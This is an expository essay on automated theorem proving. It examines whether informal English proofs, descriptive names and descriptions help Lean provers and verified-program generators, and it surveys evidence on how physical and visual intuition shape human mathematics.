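The models differ much more in what they can do with English. On the multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 52%, while the Goedel models scored 21% and 20%. If all the questions have five options, as the printed example does, the Goedel models did no better than guessing. On problems that asked for a value instead of a proof, they answered 4.9% correctly, compared with 67% and 58% for the DeepSeek models. A prover that can't pick the optional stopping theorem from a list probably won't benefit from reading the theorem's name.

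The Goedel models may have done worse simply because there was extra text. Training on one fixed format can make a model fragile, so an irrelevant sentence of the same length might have hurt them as much. Yuan and colleagues report no control with irrelevant text. They suggest that specialized provers would benefit more from formal guidance, but they didn't test this. The idea is plausible, and the intermediate claims in ProofCompass give it a little support.

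### What makes a plan useful

It is tempting to explain the conflict by difficulty, since informal proofs made the largest difference on the hardest contest problems and very little on miniF2F or Yu and colleagues' set. But the FATE problems are harder still for these models, and there correct informal proofs led almost nowhere. Three quantities account for the results better. Let q be the chance that a prover's own plan is sound, q′ the chance that the supplied plan is sound, and r the chance that the prover can turn a sound plan into a Lean proof. If unsound plans always fail, the supplied plan changes the success rate by

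q′r − qr = (q′ − q)r.

The gain is large only when the supplied plan is much better than the prover's own and the prover is good at writing Lean. With q = 0.05, q′ = 0.8 and r = 0.4, for example, success rises from 2% to 32%. Goedel-Architect's nine problems look like this case, because the system could write Lean well enough to solve most of PutnamBench, but its own plans for these problems kept failing. On FATE, DeepSeek-R1 had a q of about 0.7 on the easier half and 0.3 on the harder half, but r was close to zero on both, so even a perfect plan would hardly have helped. The argument modulo 7 had a q′ of zero, so it could not have been better than the prover's own plan.

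Difficulty matters mainly because it lowers q. On an easy problem, the prover either already has a sound plan or can manage without one, as it did when Minerva's drafts were useless, so a bad plan does less harm than the formula implies. If a problem is hard because of its ideas, q falls but r may stay high, and a supplied proof should help most in this case. If it is hard because the library lacks the right definitions, r falls as well.

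A supplied plan can also change r. If a specialized model handles the text poorly, r drops to a lower value r′, and the difference becomes q′r′ − qr, which can be negative even when the advice is perfect. That would explain the Goedel models' results in MathAdv. It may also explain part of Yu and colleagues' result. Mean perplexity rose from 1.93 to 5.07 when they added a solution, which suggests that the text was unlike the prover's training data.

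This account is a guess made after seeing the results, and no experiment has measured all of these quantities on one set of problems. Someone could do so by giving several provers the same correct, flawed and irrelevant proofs for problems of varying difficulty, with the correct ones both in English and as bare Lean lemmas. If the informal-first view is right, provers should do better with the English version on problems that need a new idea. The studies so far show that sound plans help provers that can carry them out, which is consistent with all three views, but they don't show whether English is the best way to write those plans.

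### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Work meant to be new mathematics now also combines informal and formal proofs. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a result on where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, a special class of geometric objects. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

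For the results that have no Lean proof, the model completed an argument in prose without a formal proof to confirm it. For the rest, the manuscript and the Lean proof don't show which came first. The model may have finished the prose and then formalized it, as in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, or found the proof in Lean and written it up afterwards, or gone back and forth, changing the argument each time a lemma failed. Dated working records would help settle this, especially if they showed how often trying to formalize the prose exposed a mistake in it and whether the repair began in English or in Lean.

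## What happens when names and descriptions are removed

A prover that receives no informal proof still reads some English, because people give formal definitions and theorems descriptive names. For example, the Lean theorem `add_comm` states that addition is commutative (a + b = b + a). Because Lean's kernel ignores the wording of names, an experimenter can replace every name in a file with a random string without changing the mathematics.

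### One theorem with and without its names

The theorem that 0 + n = n needs a proof if the rules for addition cover only what happens on the right: a + 0 = a, and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. With `succ d` for the number after d, a Lean proof looks like this:

```
theorem zero_add (n : MyNat) : add zero n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rw [add_zero]
  | succ d hd => rw [add_succ, hd]
```

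The proof uses induction, and `rw` rewrites the goal with a known equation. When n is zero, the rule `add_zero` is enough. Otherwise `add_succ` moves the "+ 1" outside the sum, and `hd`, the assumption that the theorem holds for d, completes the proof. With random strings for names, the same proof might look like this:

```
theorem kT7w (n : Qz4) : vR9 pX2 n = n := by
  induction n with
  | pX2 => rw [w3Lk]
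  | hB6 d hd => rw [m8Jf, hd]
```

A prover can still use a lemma with a meaningless name, such as `m8Jf`, if the prompt includes its statement, `vR9 a (hB6 b) = hB6 (vR9 a b)`.

### The Obfuscated Natural Number Game

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, made this change throughout the Natural Number Game, the introduction to Lean that was also used to test Minimo. Li's version has 68 theorems that build up arithmetic from its axioms through addition, multiplication, powers and inequalities. The prompt included the definitions and all the earlier theorems, so a model didn't have to remember a library. It also limited the model to basic tactics, excluding those that solve arithmetic problems automatically.

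Li used six noise levels, λ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At each level, Li replaced each character of a name with probability λ^2.5 and also inserted and deleted some characters. At level 0.2 this changes about 2% of the characters, so `add_comm` usually stays the same. At 0.8 it changes about 57%, and at 1 nothing is left of the original name. Each of five models attempted every theorem five times at each level, or 2,040 attempts per model.

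For each model, Li tested whether average scores differed across the six noise levels by more than the variation between runs would explain. A p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the noise level had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Model | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
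| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | below 0.0001 |

Accuracy fell significantly for the two models Li classes as general, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. It did not change significantly for the three Li classes as reasoning models. All five took longer to answer. Li concludes that the general models were matching familiar patterns of words, while the reasoning models could follow the logical structure without those patterns.

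The p-values don't measure how much accuracy each model lost, because a small but consistent fall can produce a lower p-value than a larger, more erratic one. Li gives the scores only in a chart and doesn't state in the text how many theorems a model stopped proving.

A non-significant result also doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. Each model's test used 30 scores, five at each noise level. Suppose a model's score normally varies by about three points (two theorems out of 68) from run to run, and renaming lowers its average score by three points at every noise level above zero. A test of this size would miss that loss more often than not. To show that reasoning models are robust, Li would need to report a range of plausible losses and show that even the largest was small.

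The contrast between the two groups is weaker still. The p-values for GPT-4o and GPT-5 fall on opposite sides of 0.05, but Li reports no test of whether GPT-4o lost more accuracy than GPT-5. Because there are five tests of accuracy, a cautious analyst might also lower the threshold to 0.01, which would leave only the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 significant. The experiment is good evidence that names affect at least one capable model's accuracy, but not that the others are unaffected.

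Li attributes the longer response times to the models having to work out an unfamiliar context. That may be right, but tokenization could also explain them. Li kept the names roughly the same length in characters, but a random string usually breaks into more tokens than `add_comm` does, so the models probably had more to read and copy. The times are also for calls to online services, whose speed can vary with demand. Counting the tokens in each model's reasoning would measure more directly how much reasoning it did.

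### What stayed in the prompt

Random names don't fully hide the subject of the game. Any operation that satisfies the two rules above is addition, whatever its name, and textbooks have presented arithmetic this way for more than a century. A model could therefore recognize the pattern and reuse a standard proof. Li acknowledges this, but reports that no model translated the random names back or mentioned Peano's axioms, the usual name for these rules. This is some evidence against such reuse, but a model can reuse a familiar argument without naming its source. The tactic `induction` also kept its name, which is a strong hint about how to prove most of these theorems. Li suggests that a stricter test would use an invented set of axioms.

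The prompt also asked each model to write a "Draft", a plan for the proof in ordinary language, before the Lean code. So the models could still reason in words after Li removed the names. A model could write "use induction on the right-hand argument, then apply the rule for the next element" and carry out this plan with any labels. Success here therefore doesn't count against the informal-first view.

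Removing both the names and the written reasoning would be more informative than removing either alone. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is convenient for this test because it can also write proofs without reasoning in words. Suppose its score fell by 2 points without the names, 5 without the written reasoning, and 15 without both. Names and written reasoning would then be partial substitutes, and each single ablation would understate how much the prover depends on language. If the score fell by about 7 points without both, the two would be contributing separately.

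A model trained on ordinary names may also do worse on random ones because they are unfamiliar. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, show that provers are sensitive even to changes that don't affect the English. They rewrote each of the 488 miniF2F problems in 5 to 15 ways, for example by reordering terms, and used Lean to certify that each version was equivalent to the original. On the validation problems, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, writing proofs without reasoning in words, solved 78.4% of the originals within eight attempts but only 71.1% when given a randomly chosen rewrite of each. On the test problems, the score fell from 61.7% to 59.7%.

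Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the larger fall on the validation problems to the prover's dependence on forms it had encountered during development. An unfamiliar form sometimes helped, though. On some problems, the prover failed all 64 attempts at the original version but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewritten one. The researchers renamed variables in some of the rewrites but didn't measure the effect of renaming separately. A fall in Li's test could therefore reflect the same general sensitivity to form rather than a loss of meaning.

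Training on arbitrary names should reduce the fragility. NanoProof's developers renamed hypotheses at random but didn't report results without the renaming. Li changed the names only after training, so the experiment can't show how well a prover trained on meaningless names from the start would do.

### Libraries too large to include in a prompt

In the Natural Number Game, a model can read every theorem it is allowed to use. Mathlib has more than 285,000 theorems (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026, *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*), and at 50 tokens each, their statements would total about 14 million tokens. So a prover using Mathlib usually has to remember the theorem it needs or search for it, and descriptive names help with both.

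Nabi and colleagues built a search that relies directly on names. It takes the Lean names in the problem, prompts a language model to suggest prefixes of other relevant names, and looks for matches in Mathlib's index. If someone replaced all of Mathlib's names with random strings, the model's suggestions would match nothing.

Losing this search alone would do little harm. Nabi and colleagues tested five models on miniF2F with the search, with a hand-checked map of 364 basic theorems and definitions, with both, and with neither. Neither addition, alone or combined with the other, raised any model's score by more than 3 points. Fine-tuning on Lean proofs made a much larger difference: Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 33 to 38 points higher than Qwen3, the general model it started from, across the four setups.

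Much of what a model learns from that fine-tuning is probably links between names and uses, such as when to write `Nat.le_trans`. Renaming the library would break those links. The resulting loss could be far larger than anything in Li's test, but it wouldn't show how much the English meaning of the names had helped, because the model would also lose links it could have memorized even if the theorems had only numbers for names.

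Researchers could separate the effect of a name's familiarity from the effect of its meaning by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on ordinary Lean proofs and another on the same proofs with every library name consistently replaced by a meaningless label. After enough training, both copies would know their own labels, so any remaining gap in performance would come from the meaning of the names, including how it helps a model guess the name of a theorem it has rarely seen. Such guesses can be wrong. In the FATE tests of advanced algebra, DeepSeek-R1 often cited library theorems that don't exist, and a regular naming convention makes it easier to invent a plausible one.

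Some provers ignore variable names by design. Nazrin, for example, represents each goal as a graph without them. Olejniczak and colleagues note that graph-based provers have struggled more on harder problems than provers built on language models. But language models also benefit from much more pretraining, so this difference doesn't show that ignoring names is a handicap.

### Renamed programs

Researchers have tested renaming more thoroughly on ordinary computer programs, where names also carry meaning for readers but don't affect how the program runs. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked language models to say what a program was for and to predict its output. Renaming doesn't change a program's output, so a model that followed the code step by step should predict it equally well with or without the original names.

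Explanations got much worse after renaming when the original names described the program's purpose. On ClassEval, a set of everyday Python classes, GPT-4o's score for describing what a class does fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. It had recognized one class as the game Minesweeper, but after renaming it described line by line how the program updates a grid, without mentioning a game. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to programming contests, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. The names in these programs are already short, and the algorithm usually shows what the program is for.

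Le and colleagues tested how four kinds of renaming affect output prediction on 37 complex classes and 96 contest solutions. The table shows the four models' average share of correct predictions on a single attempt.

| Names in the program | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
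| Words from an unrelated field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Names that suggest the wrong behaviour | 81.1% | 87.2% |

In this experiment, look-alike strings did the most harm on both the contest solutions and ClassEval, perhaps because the models struggled to keep track of which variable was which. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) treats misleading names as a separate condition because they can lead a reader to a confident but wrong interpretation. Misleading names should do the most harm if the models need names mainly for their meaning, but they did less harm than placeholders on the contest solutions and about the same on ClassEval. With so few programs, small differences in the table mean little, but the damage from look-alike strings is large enough to take seriously.

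This suggests a problem with the random strings in Li's test too, because they may be hard to copy and tell apart as well as meaningless. A better control would use familiar but irrelevant words, like Hilbert's tables, chairs and beer glasses. A model could then copy the names and tell them apart easily without learning anything from them.

Names can also help a model recall an answer it has seen before. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model predicted the output for the old input instead. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick did this 9 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and 3 times with misleading names. The Natural Number Game and its solutions are public, so part of the accuracy that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost in Li's test may also have come from memorized proofs.

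### Verified programs with and without descriptions

A description can help a model write a program, just as an informal proof can help it prove a theorem. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A benchmark for vericoding*. A model receives a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do, and has to write both the program and a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus. Dafny and Verus are designed for verified software and pass most of the proof work to automatic solvers.

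One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to be a valid binary number whose value is the sum of the two inputs. The description would explain this in English. Bursuc and colleagues compared results with and without descriptions on Verina, one of the collections in the benchmark. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of nine models solved it, usually within five attempts.

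| Language | Whole benchmark, specification only | Verina, specification only | Verina, with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 46.8% | 37.8% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 25.4% | Not reported |

The whole-benchmark figure for Lean excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, which Bursuc and colleagues report separately. They suggest that the models score low on Lean mostly because their Lean training was largely in mathematics, not program verification.

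With descriptions, the average score of the nine models fell from 63.2% to 60.9% in Dafny and from 21.2% to 19.1% in Verus. This average is a better guide than the combined score, which a few lucky successes can change. Bursuc and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement and didn't extend the comparison to the rest of the benchmark, so their general conclusion that descriptions don't help is based on about 157 fairly simple tasks in two languages, neither of them Lean.

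Unlike Li, who removed names and kept the plan in words, Bursuc and colleagues removed only the descriptions. The specification for the binary task still calls its functions `valid_bitstr`, `str2int` and `add`, and an experienced programmer could infer nearly everything in the description from those names. The result shows that a description adds little to a readable specification, but it doesn't show that a model could work from an unreadable one.

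The models also needed less help understanding the task than proving the result. Bursuc and colleagues found that the models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs, and a description of what a program should do contains little information about how to prove it correct. A description could even make a task harder if it includes a requirement that the specification doesn't, because a model might try to prove it. That might explain the slightly lower scores, though nobody has tested this.

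### Deciding what to prove

A program can meet its specification and still be useless. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof assistant will accept the proof. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. A model gets full credit for meeting these flawed specifications, so the scores can't show whether a description would have helped it detect the flaws.

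The sorting specification lacks only a mathematical condition, that the output contain the same items as the input. Other specifications depend on facts about the world. A prover can show that a set of traffic lights never gives crossing roads a green light at the same time, but lights that stay red forever also have this property. To write a better specification, someone has to know that drivers need to get through the junction, pedestrians cross slowly, and cars take time to stop. Once these requirements are in formal language, a prover can check the lights against them without a definition of a car.

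In 2025 a researcher at the software company Galois used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to formalize a paper on concurrent programs that the researcher had worked on 15 years earlier. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* divides the work into five tasks: deciding which concepts and theorems the theory needs, expressing them in Lean, breaking large theorems into lemmas, proving the lemmas, and finding out why Lean rejected something. The researcher had first tried models designed only to prove individual theorems and found them of little help. The general-purpose agent could work on all five tasks, but the researcher still had to direct it and thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

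The most damaging mistakes were conceptual ones that Lean accepted. The agent misunderstood parts of the theory, wrote the misunderstandings into the comments, and relied on those comments in later work. The researcher estimated that definitions made up more than 60% of the code, and Lean can't check whether a definition captures the intended idea. The English comments helped the agent keep track of the project, but they also preserved its errors, which only someone who understood the intended theory could correct.

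This division of labour matters for the proposals to improve safety by training a prover on mathematics and computer science alone. Such a prover might be able to check an AI system against a safety specification without knowing much about people. But a person, or another AI system with much broader knowledge, would have to decide what counts as harm and write that into the specification.

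## Physical and spatial intuition in mathematics

People need knowledge of the world to write a good safety specification, and many mathematicians say they use it in pure mathematics too. They picture shapes, imagine things moving and borrow ideas from physics. If physical experience were essential to mathematics, a prover that had never seen or handled anything would be at a serious disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage would depend on whether experience helps people find statements worth proving, find proofs, or check them. On benchmarks like miniF2F, people supply the statements and a proof assistant checks the proofs, so the scores mostly measure how well a prover finds proofs.

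*Visual thinking and simplicity in proof* (2018) discusses the well-known picture proof that 1 + 2 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2. The picture is a staircase of unit squares, with one square in the first column, two in the second and n in the last. A straight line from the bottom left corner to the top right corner leaves a large triangle of area n²/2 below it and n small triangles above it, each with area 1/2. Some people hold that the picture encodes a proof by induction. Others hold that it only suggests the induction, or that it lets the mind's eye grasp the result without induction.

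A prover that already has the formula for the sum can do without the picture, since it only has to confirm that adding n + 1 to n²/2 + n/2 gives (n + 1)²/2 + (n + 1)/2, which is routine algebra. The picture is much more useful to someone who doesn't yet know the formula.

### Archimedes and the lever

In the *Method*, a letter to Eratosthenes, Archimedes explained how he found areas and volumes by imagining shapes on a balance. One of his results gives the area between a parabola and a line that cuts it. In modern coordinates, one example uses the region under the curve y = x(1 − x) from x = 0 to x = 1, and the triangle under the line y = 1 − x, which is tangent to the curve at x = 1.

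We cut both shapes into thin vertical strips. At distance x from the origin, the triangle's strip has height 1 − x and the curved region's strip has height x(1 − x), which is x times as much. We put a pivot at the origin. By the law of the lever, two weights balance when weight times distance is the same on both sides. So if we hang the curved region's strip at distance 1 on the other side of the pivot, it balances the triangle's strip where it lies. Hanging every strip this way makes the whole curved region, at distance 1, balance the whole triangle. The triangle has area 1/2 and its centre of gravity is 1/3 from the pivot, so the curved region has area 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. That is four-thirds of the area of the largest triangle that fits inside the region, which is how Archimedes stated the result.

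Archimedes did not accept this as a proof, and he gave a purely geometrical one elsewhere. But he remarked that a proof is easier to find once the mechanical method has given some knowledge of the question. He usually proved that an area had a certain value by showing that it could be neither larger nor smaller, so he had to know the value first. The lever therefore helped him find the statement and, indirectly, the proof, but it played no part in checking the proof.

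The argument also uses very little physics. A program could apply the law of the lever as a formula without any physical experience. Such experience probably mattered more in giving Archimedes the idea of weighing a parabola against a triangle, which the formula alone doesn't suggest.

### What mathematicians say about their own thinking

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked colleagues in America how they thought and described their answers in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). Most of them reported vague images, not words or algebraic symbols. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) quotes Albert Einstein's reply, in which he called the elements of his thought "of visual and muscular type". George Pólya was one exception. He told Hadamard that the decisive idea often came to him with a well-chosen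 word or sentence.

Hadamard described the images he used to follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and add 1, any prime factor of the result must be new, because dividing the result by any of the original five primes leaves a remainder of 1. Hadamard pictured the five primes as a confused mass, their product as a distant point, and the next number as another point just beyond it. He placed the new prime somewhere between the mass and the first point. The picture contains almost none of the logic, and it doesn't fit this case, since 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 + 1 = 2,311 is itself prime and so belongs at the second point. Hadamard said he needed the picture to hold the parts of the argument together, which a computer can do with ordinary memory.

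The fullest account of these abilities is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry and topology, lists six faculties that matter for mathematical thinking: language; vision, spatial sense and the sense of motion; logic; intuition, association and metaphor; trained responses, such as the steps of long multiplication; and a sense of process and time. He thinks people reason better about a shape when they imagine it large enough to walk around in. He considers language a tool for thinking as well as communication, but adds that words, logic and detailed pictures can get in the way of his intuitions.

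Thurston's example is the derivative, which one can think of as a speed, the slope of a tangent, a rule for manipulating symbols, or what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. These ideas lead to the same formal definition, and he says their differences start to evaporate once someone writes it down. But they can still suggest different proofs. Someone who thinks of the derivative as a speed will expect a function with a positive derivative to increase, and will look for a proof that uses that idea.

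This is better evidence than Archimedes' lever that spatial and physical ideas help people find proofs, but it doesn't show that an automated prover needs them. People are born with powerful abilities to see and move, so it makes sense for them to turn mathematics into something they can see or move. An automated prover has different strengths, such as the ability to try thousands of tactics in Lean, and Thurston stresses how much computers and people differ.

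Introspection is also an unreliable guide to what goes on in the brain, and the people who gave these accounts are not a random sample. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) repeats a complaint by Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor that writers on mathematics tend to tell its history through famous mathematicians. Such histories leave out the images that led nowhere and the theorems that people found by manipulating symbols.

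### Counting curves with string theory

A 1991 episode is a sharper test because physicists and mathematicians got different numbers. It concerned the quintic threefold, a three-dimensional space defined by a single equation of degree five. Geometers wanted to count the rational curves of each degree in this space, meaning the curves that a single parameter can trace out. They knew that a typical quintic threefold contains 2,875 lines and 609,250 curves of degree 2, but the count for degree 3 was much harder.

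Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes approached the problem through string theory. Physicists had noticed that two differently shaped spaces can produce the same physics, a relationship called mirror symmetry. A very hard count on one space can become a manageable calculation on its mirror partner. They used this to derive a formula for every degree. The formula matched the two known counts and predicted 317,206,375 curves of degree 3.

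Two mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had meanwhile calculated 2,682,549,425 using established geometric methods and a computer program. They then found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave the physicists' number. Mathematicians proved the general formula later in the 1990s.

The physicists had found a remarkable statement but hadn't proved it. Their prediction also happened to help with checking, since its disagreement with the program's output was a good reason to look for a bug. A proof assistant would have helped too, because an attempt to formally prove the program correct would have failed.

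Mirror symmetry is better evidence for the value of broad knowledge and informal reasoning in finding new mathematics than for the value of physical experience. Nobody has seen a string, and Jaffe and Quinn (1993) point out in *Theoretical mathematics* that physicists working in this area had "no source of relevant physical facts" to guide them. Their intuition came from years of work with quantum theory, which they had learned largely from books, papers and other people. A language model can read the same books and papers, but a prover trained only on formal proofs might well miss an idea like mirror symmetry.

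*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on the class of spaces that includes the quintic threefold, describes physicists as having a feeling for what is correct long before they have a proof, and sometimes without ever having one. It raises the question of how anyone could make "proof by vibe" reliable. Mathematicians argued heatedly about much the same question soon after the curve count.

### Intuition and rigour

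Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn divide mathematical work into two stages. People first develop intuitions, conjectures and outlines of arguments, then correct them and make them reliable through proof. They compare proof to experiment in the natural sciences, and worry that the success of the physicists will tempt mathematicians to skip proof.

They give many examples of what can go wrong. Max Dehn's lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces appeared in 1910 with a faulty proof, and a correct one came only in 1957. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. They think even a correct insight can do damage, because others have little reason to fill in the details once someone has claimed full credit. They want authors to label unproved claims as conjectures and to reserve a major share of the credit for whoever proves them.

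They also argue that people who speculate successfully mostly owe their good instincts to a thorough grounding in careful, rigorous mathematics. If they are right, intuition comes largely from practice with proofs. That would fit the head-start view, since a prover can practise on a scale no person can match. But their remark is about the careers of people who also had physical experience and a native language, so it doesn't show that practice with proofs is enough on its own.

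Jaffe and Quinn cited Thurston's own work on geometrization, the idea that three-dimensional spaces break up into pieces with standard geometries, as a cautionary example. He had announced a proof for a large class of these spaces but never published it in full, and they called the result a roadblock for other researchers. Thurston replied that he did have a proof, meaning a clear and complete flow of ideas, including the details, that had survived a great deal of testing. He had difficulty conveying it to others. He sent notes to about 1,200 people, and readers told him they had spent three weeks of a seminar working out the details of a single section.

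Thurston did not want weaker standards of proof. He thought that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, not because they check formal steps, which they are usually not very good at. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly came to believe on the strength of its main ideas. Their intuition about the approach was right, but they had missed a serious gap in the proof, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired only in 1994.

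This part of the dispute matters less for provers, because a proof assistant does the checking. Neither side denied that intuition is useful for finding results. Jaffe and Quinn accepted that the insights behind Thurston's work seemed to be right. Thurston called the effort to formalize mathematics by computer "very worthwhile", although he thought formal proofs were out of reach for the time being.

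### Mathematicians in the scanner

Brain studies can test some of what mathematicians say about themselves. For *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics with functional MRI, which uses changes in blood flow to estimate brain activity. The participants heard short spoken statements, thought about each one for four seconds, and then classified it as true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about advanced mathematics, such as the false claim that an infinite group can have only finitely many subgroups, and others were about history or nature.

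The mathematicians correctly classified 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements. The other academics did about as well on general knowledge (64%) but scored only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%.

When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in parietal, temporal and frontal areas on both sides of the brain. The pattern was nearly the same for algebra, analysis, topology and geometry. These areas overlapped with those that responded to simple arithmetic and to the sight of numerals, but hardly at all with those that responded to sentences and general knowledge. Amalric and Dehaene also examined seven language regions in the left hemisphere. Mathematical statements activated these no more than general-knowledge statements did, and sometimes less. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result, because even easy mathematics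 activated the mathematical areas more than hard general-knowledge questions did.

This agrees well with Hadamard's survey, but participants had four seconds to decide whether a claim sounded true, which is closer to judging a conjecture than to proving a theorem. The overlap with areas for number and space also doesn't show that anyone was picturing a shape, since the same parietal areas help direct attention and guide the hands. Nor can the scans show how the pattern arose. Daniel Ansari, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that expertise might change how people do arithmetic, or arithmetic might lay the foundation for expertise. He suggested scanning people while they learn advanced mathematics.

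Brain injuries are closer to an ablation than brain imaging is, because an injury removes an ability, while imaging only records which areas are active. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with extensive left-hemisphere damage and severe aphasia, the loss of the ability to use or understand language. The men had lost most of their grammar. They understood the words "lion", "man" and "hunted", but couldn't tell "the lion hunted the man" from "the man hunted the lion". They could still calculate, and had no trouble with 52 − 11 and 11 − 52, where the order matters in the same way.

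Other patients lose both abilities. *Beyond language* examined people with the logopenic variant of primary progressive aphasia, a degenerative disease that affects language. According to the review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, the study compared 14 patients with 28 healthy people and found that calculation was the patients' most impaired number skill. The two groups still differed in overall number ability after the researchers controlled for language performance. The disease may damage parietal areas that handle numbers as well as areas that handle language, so this finding is compatible with Varley and colleagues' result.

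The three men with aphasia did arithmetic rather than search for proofs, and they had learned mathematics before their injuries, when their language was intact. As The Psychologist points out, the study therefore leaves open whether people need language to learn mathematics. AlphaProof leaves a similar question open, because it writes no English but learned from text.

Several researchers think language does matter during learning. Dehaene (2017) notes the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's view that language lets people combine their separate inborn systems for things like number and space, and go beyond the limits of each. Amalric and Dehaene also allow that words may support learning temporarily. An adult's brain could then show little use of language during mathematics even if learning it as a child required words.

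### Blind mathematicians

If mathematics depended on seeing, people who lost their sight early should find it harder or do it differently. Amalric and colleagues repeated the scanning experiment with three blind mathematicians and added a second, simpler set of statements. The table gives the percentage of statements each person classified correctly.

| Participant | Lost sight | Advanced mathematics | General knowledge | Simpler geometry |
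|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Between ages 3 and 10 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 100% |
| B | At age 11 | 78.6% | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| C | Blind from birth | 44.4% | 64.3% | 83.3% |
| Sighted mathematicians | – | 63% | 65% | 79.9% |

All three blind mathematicians did at least as well as the sighted group on simple geometry. Their mathematical thinking activated much the same brain areas as in sighted mathematicians, along with some of the visual cortex. Amalric and colleagues could not tell whether the extra activity reflected mental images or whether the brain was using otherwise unused visual areas for something else.

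They conclude that their results refute a link between mathematical expertise and visual experience. That seems too strong for a study of three people, two of whom could see when they first learned about shapes and numbers. Participant C, the only one who had never seen, found the advanced statements hard and showed little brain activity in response to them, perhaps because he had less mathematical training. His results on the simpler statements are the best evidence in the study, and good evidence that sight isn't strictly necessary for that level of mathematics.

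The review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* finds that blind children count and do mental arithmetic as well as sighted children, or better, though they use their fingers less. But *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* reports that early vision loss affects how children represent numbers, so visually impaired children may reach the same answers in a somewhat different way.

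Blind people learn about space by touching things and moving around, so the study shows that mathematicians can manage without sight, but not that they could manage without any spatial knowledge. No comparable group of people has grown up without any experience of space, so this would be easier to test on a machine.

### Diagrams for AlphaGeometry2

Chervonyi and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a family of AlphaGeometry2 models from scratch on problems that included a picture of the diagram as well as the usual text. A program drew each picture by choosing rough positions for the points and adjusting them until all the problem's conditions held.

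The models looked promising during training, but one used on its own solved no more olympiad problems than before. It did produce slightly different auxiliary points, so adding it to the other models raised the total solved, though Chervonyi and colleagues don't say by how much. As with the models pretrained on text, the benefit may come from variety alone.

They offer several reasons why the picture didn't help more. Olympiad diagrams are crowded, and the model cuts an image into separate patches, losing some spatial information. Models that combine vision and language are also poor at basic visual tasks. The text already includes facts measured from the diagram, and the symbolic engine can check details such as whether two triangles have the same orientation. They also argue that solving geometry problems is mostly algebraic reasoning, since many human contestants solve very hard problems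 with complex numbers or trigonometry, without relying on the figure.

A better image model should solve more problems if the trouble is crowded pictures or weak vision, but not if geometry is mostly algebra. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because the picture largely repeated the measured facts in the text. Removing those facts from the text given to both kinds of model would show whether a picture can replace them.

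The image models had also learned nothing about the physical world, because their training images showed only machine-drawn points, lines and circles, never a door swinging on its hinges or a ball rolling downhill. To test whether physical knowledge helps, researchers could pretrain one image model on ordinary photographs and video, start another from random weights, give both the same geometry training, and compare the points they suggest.
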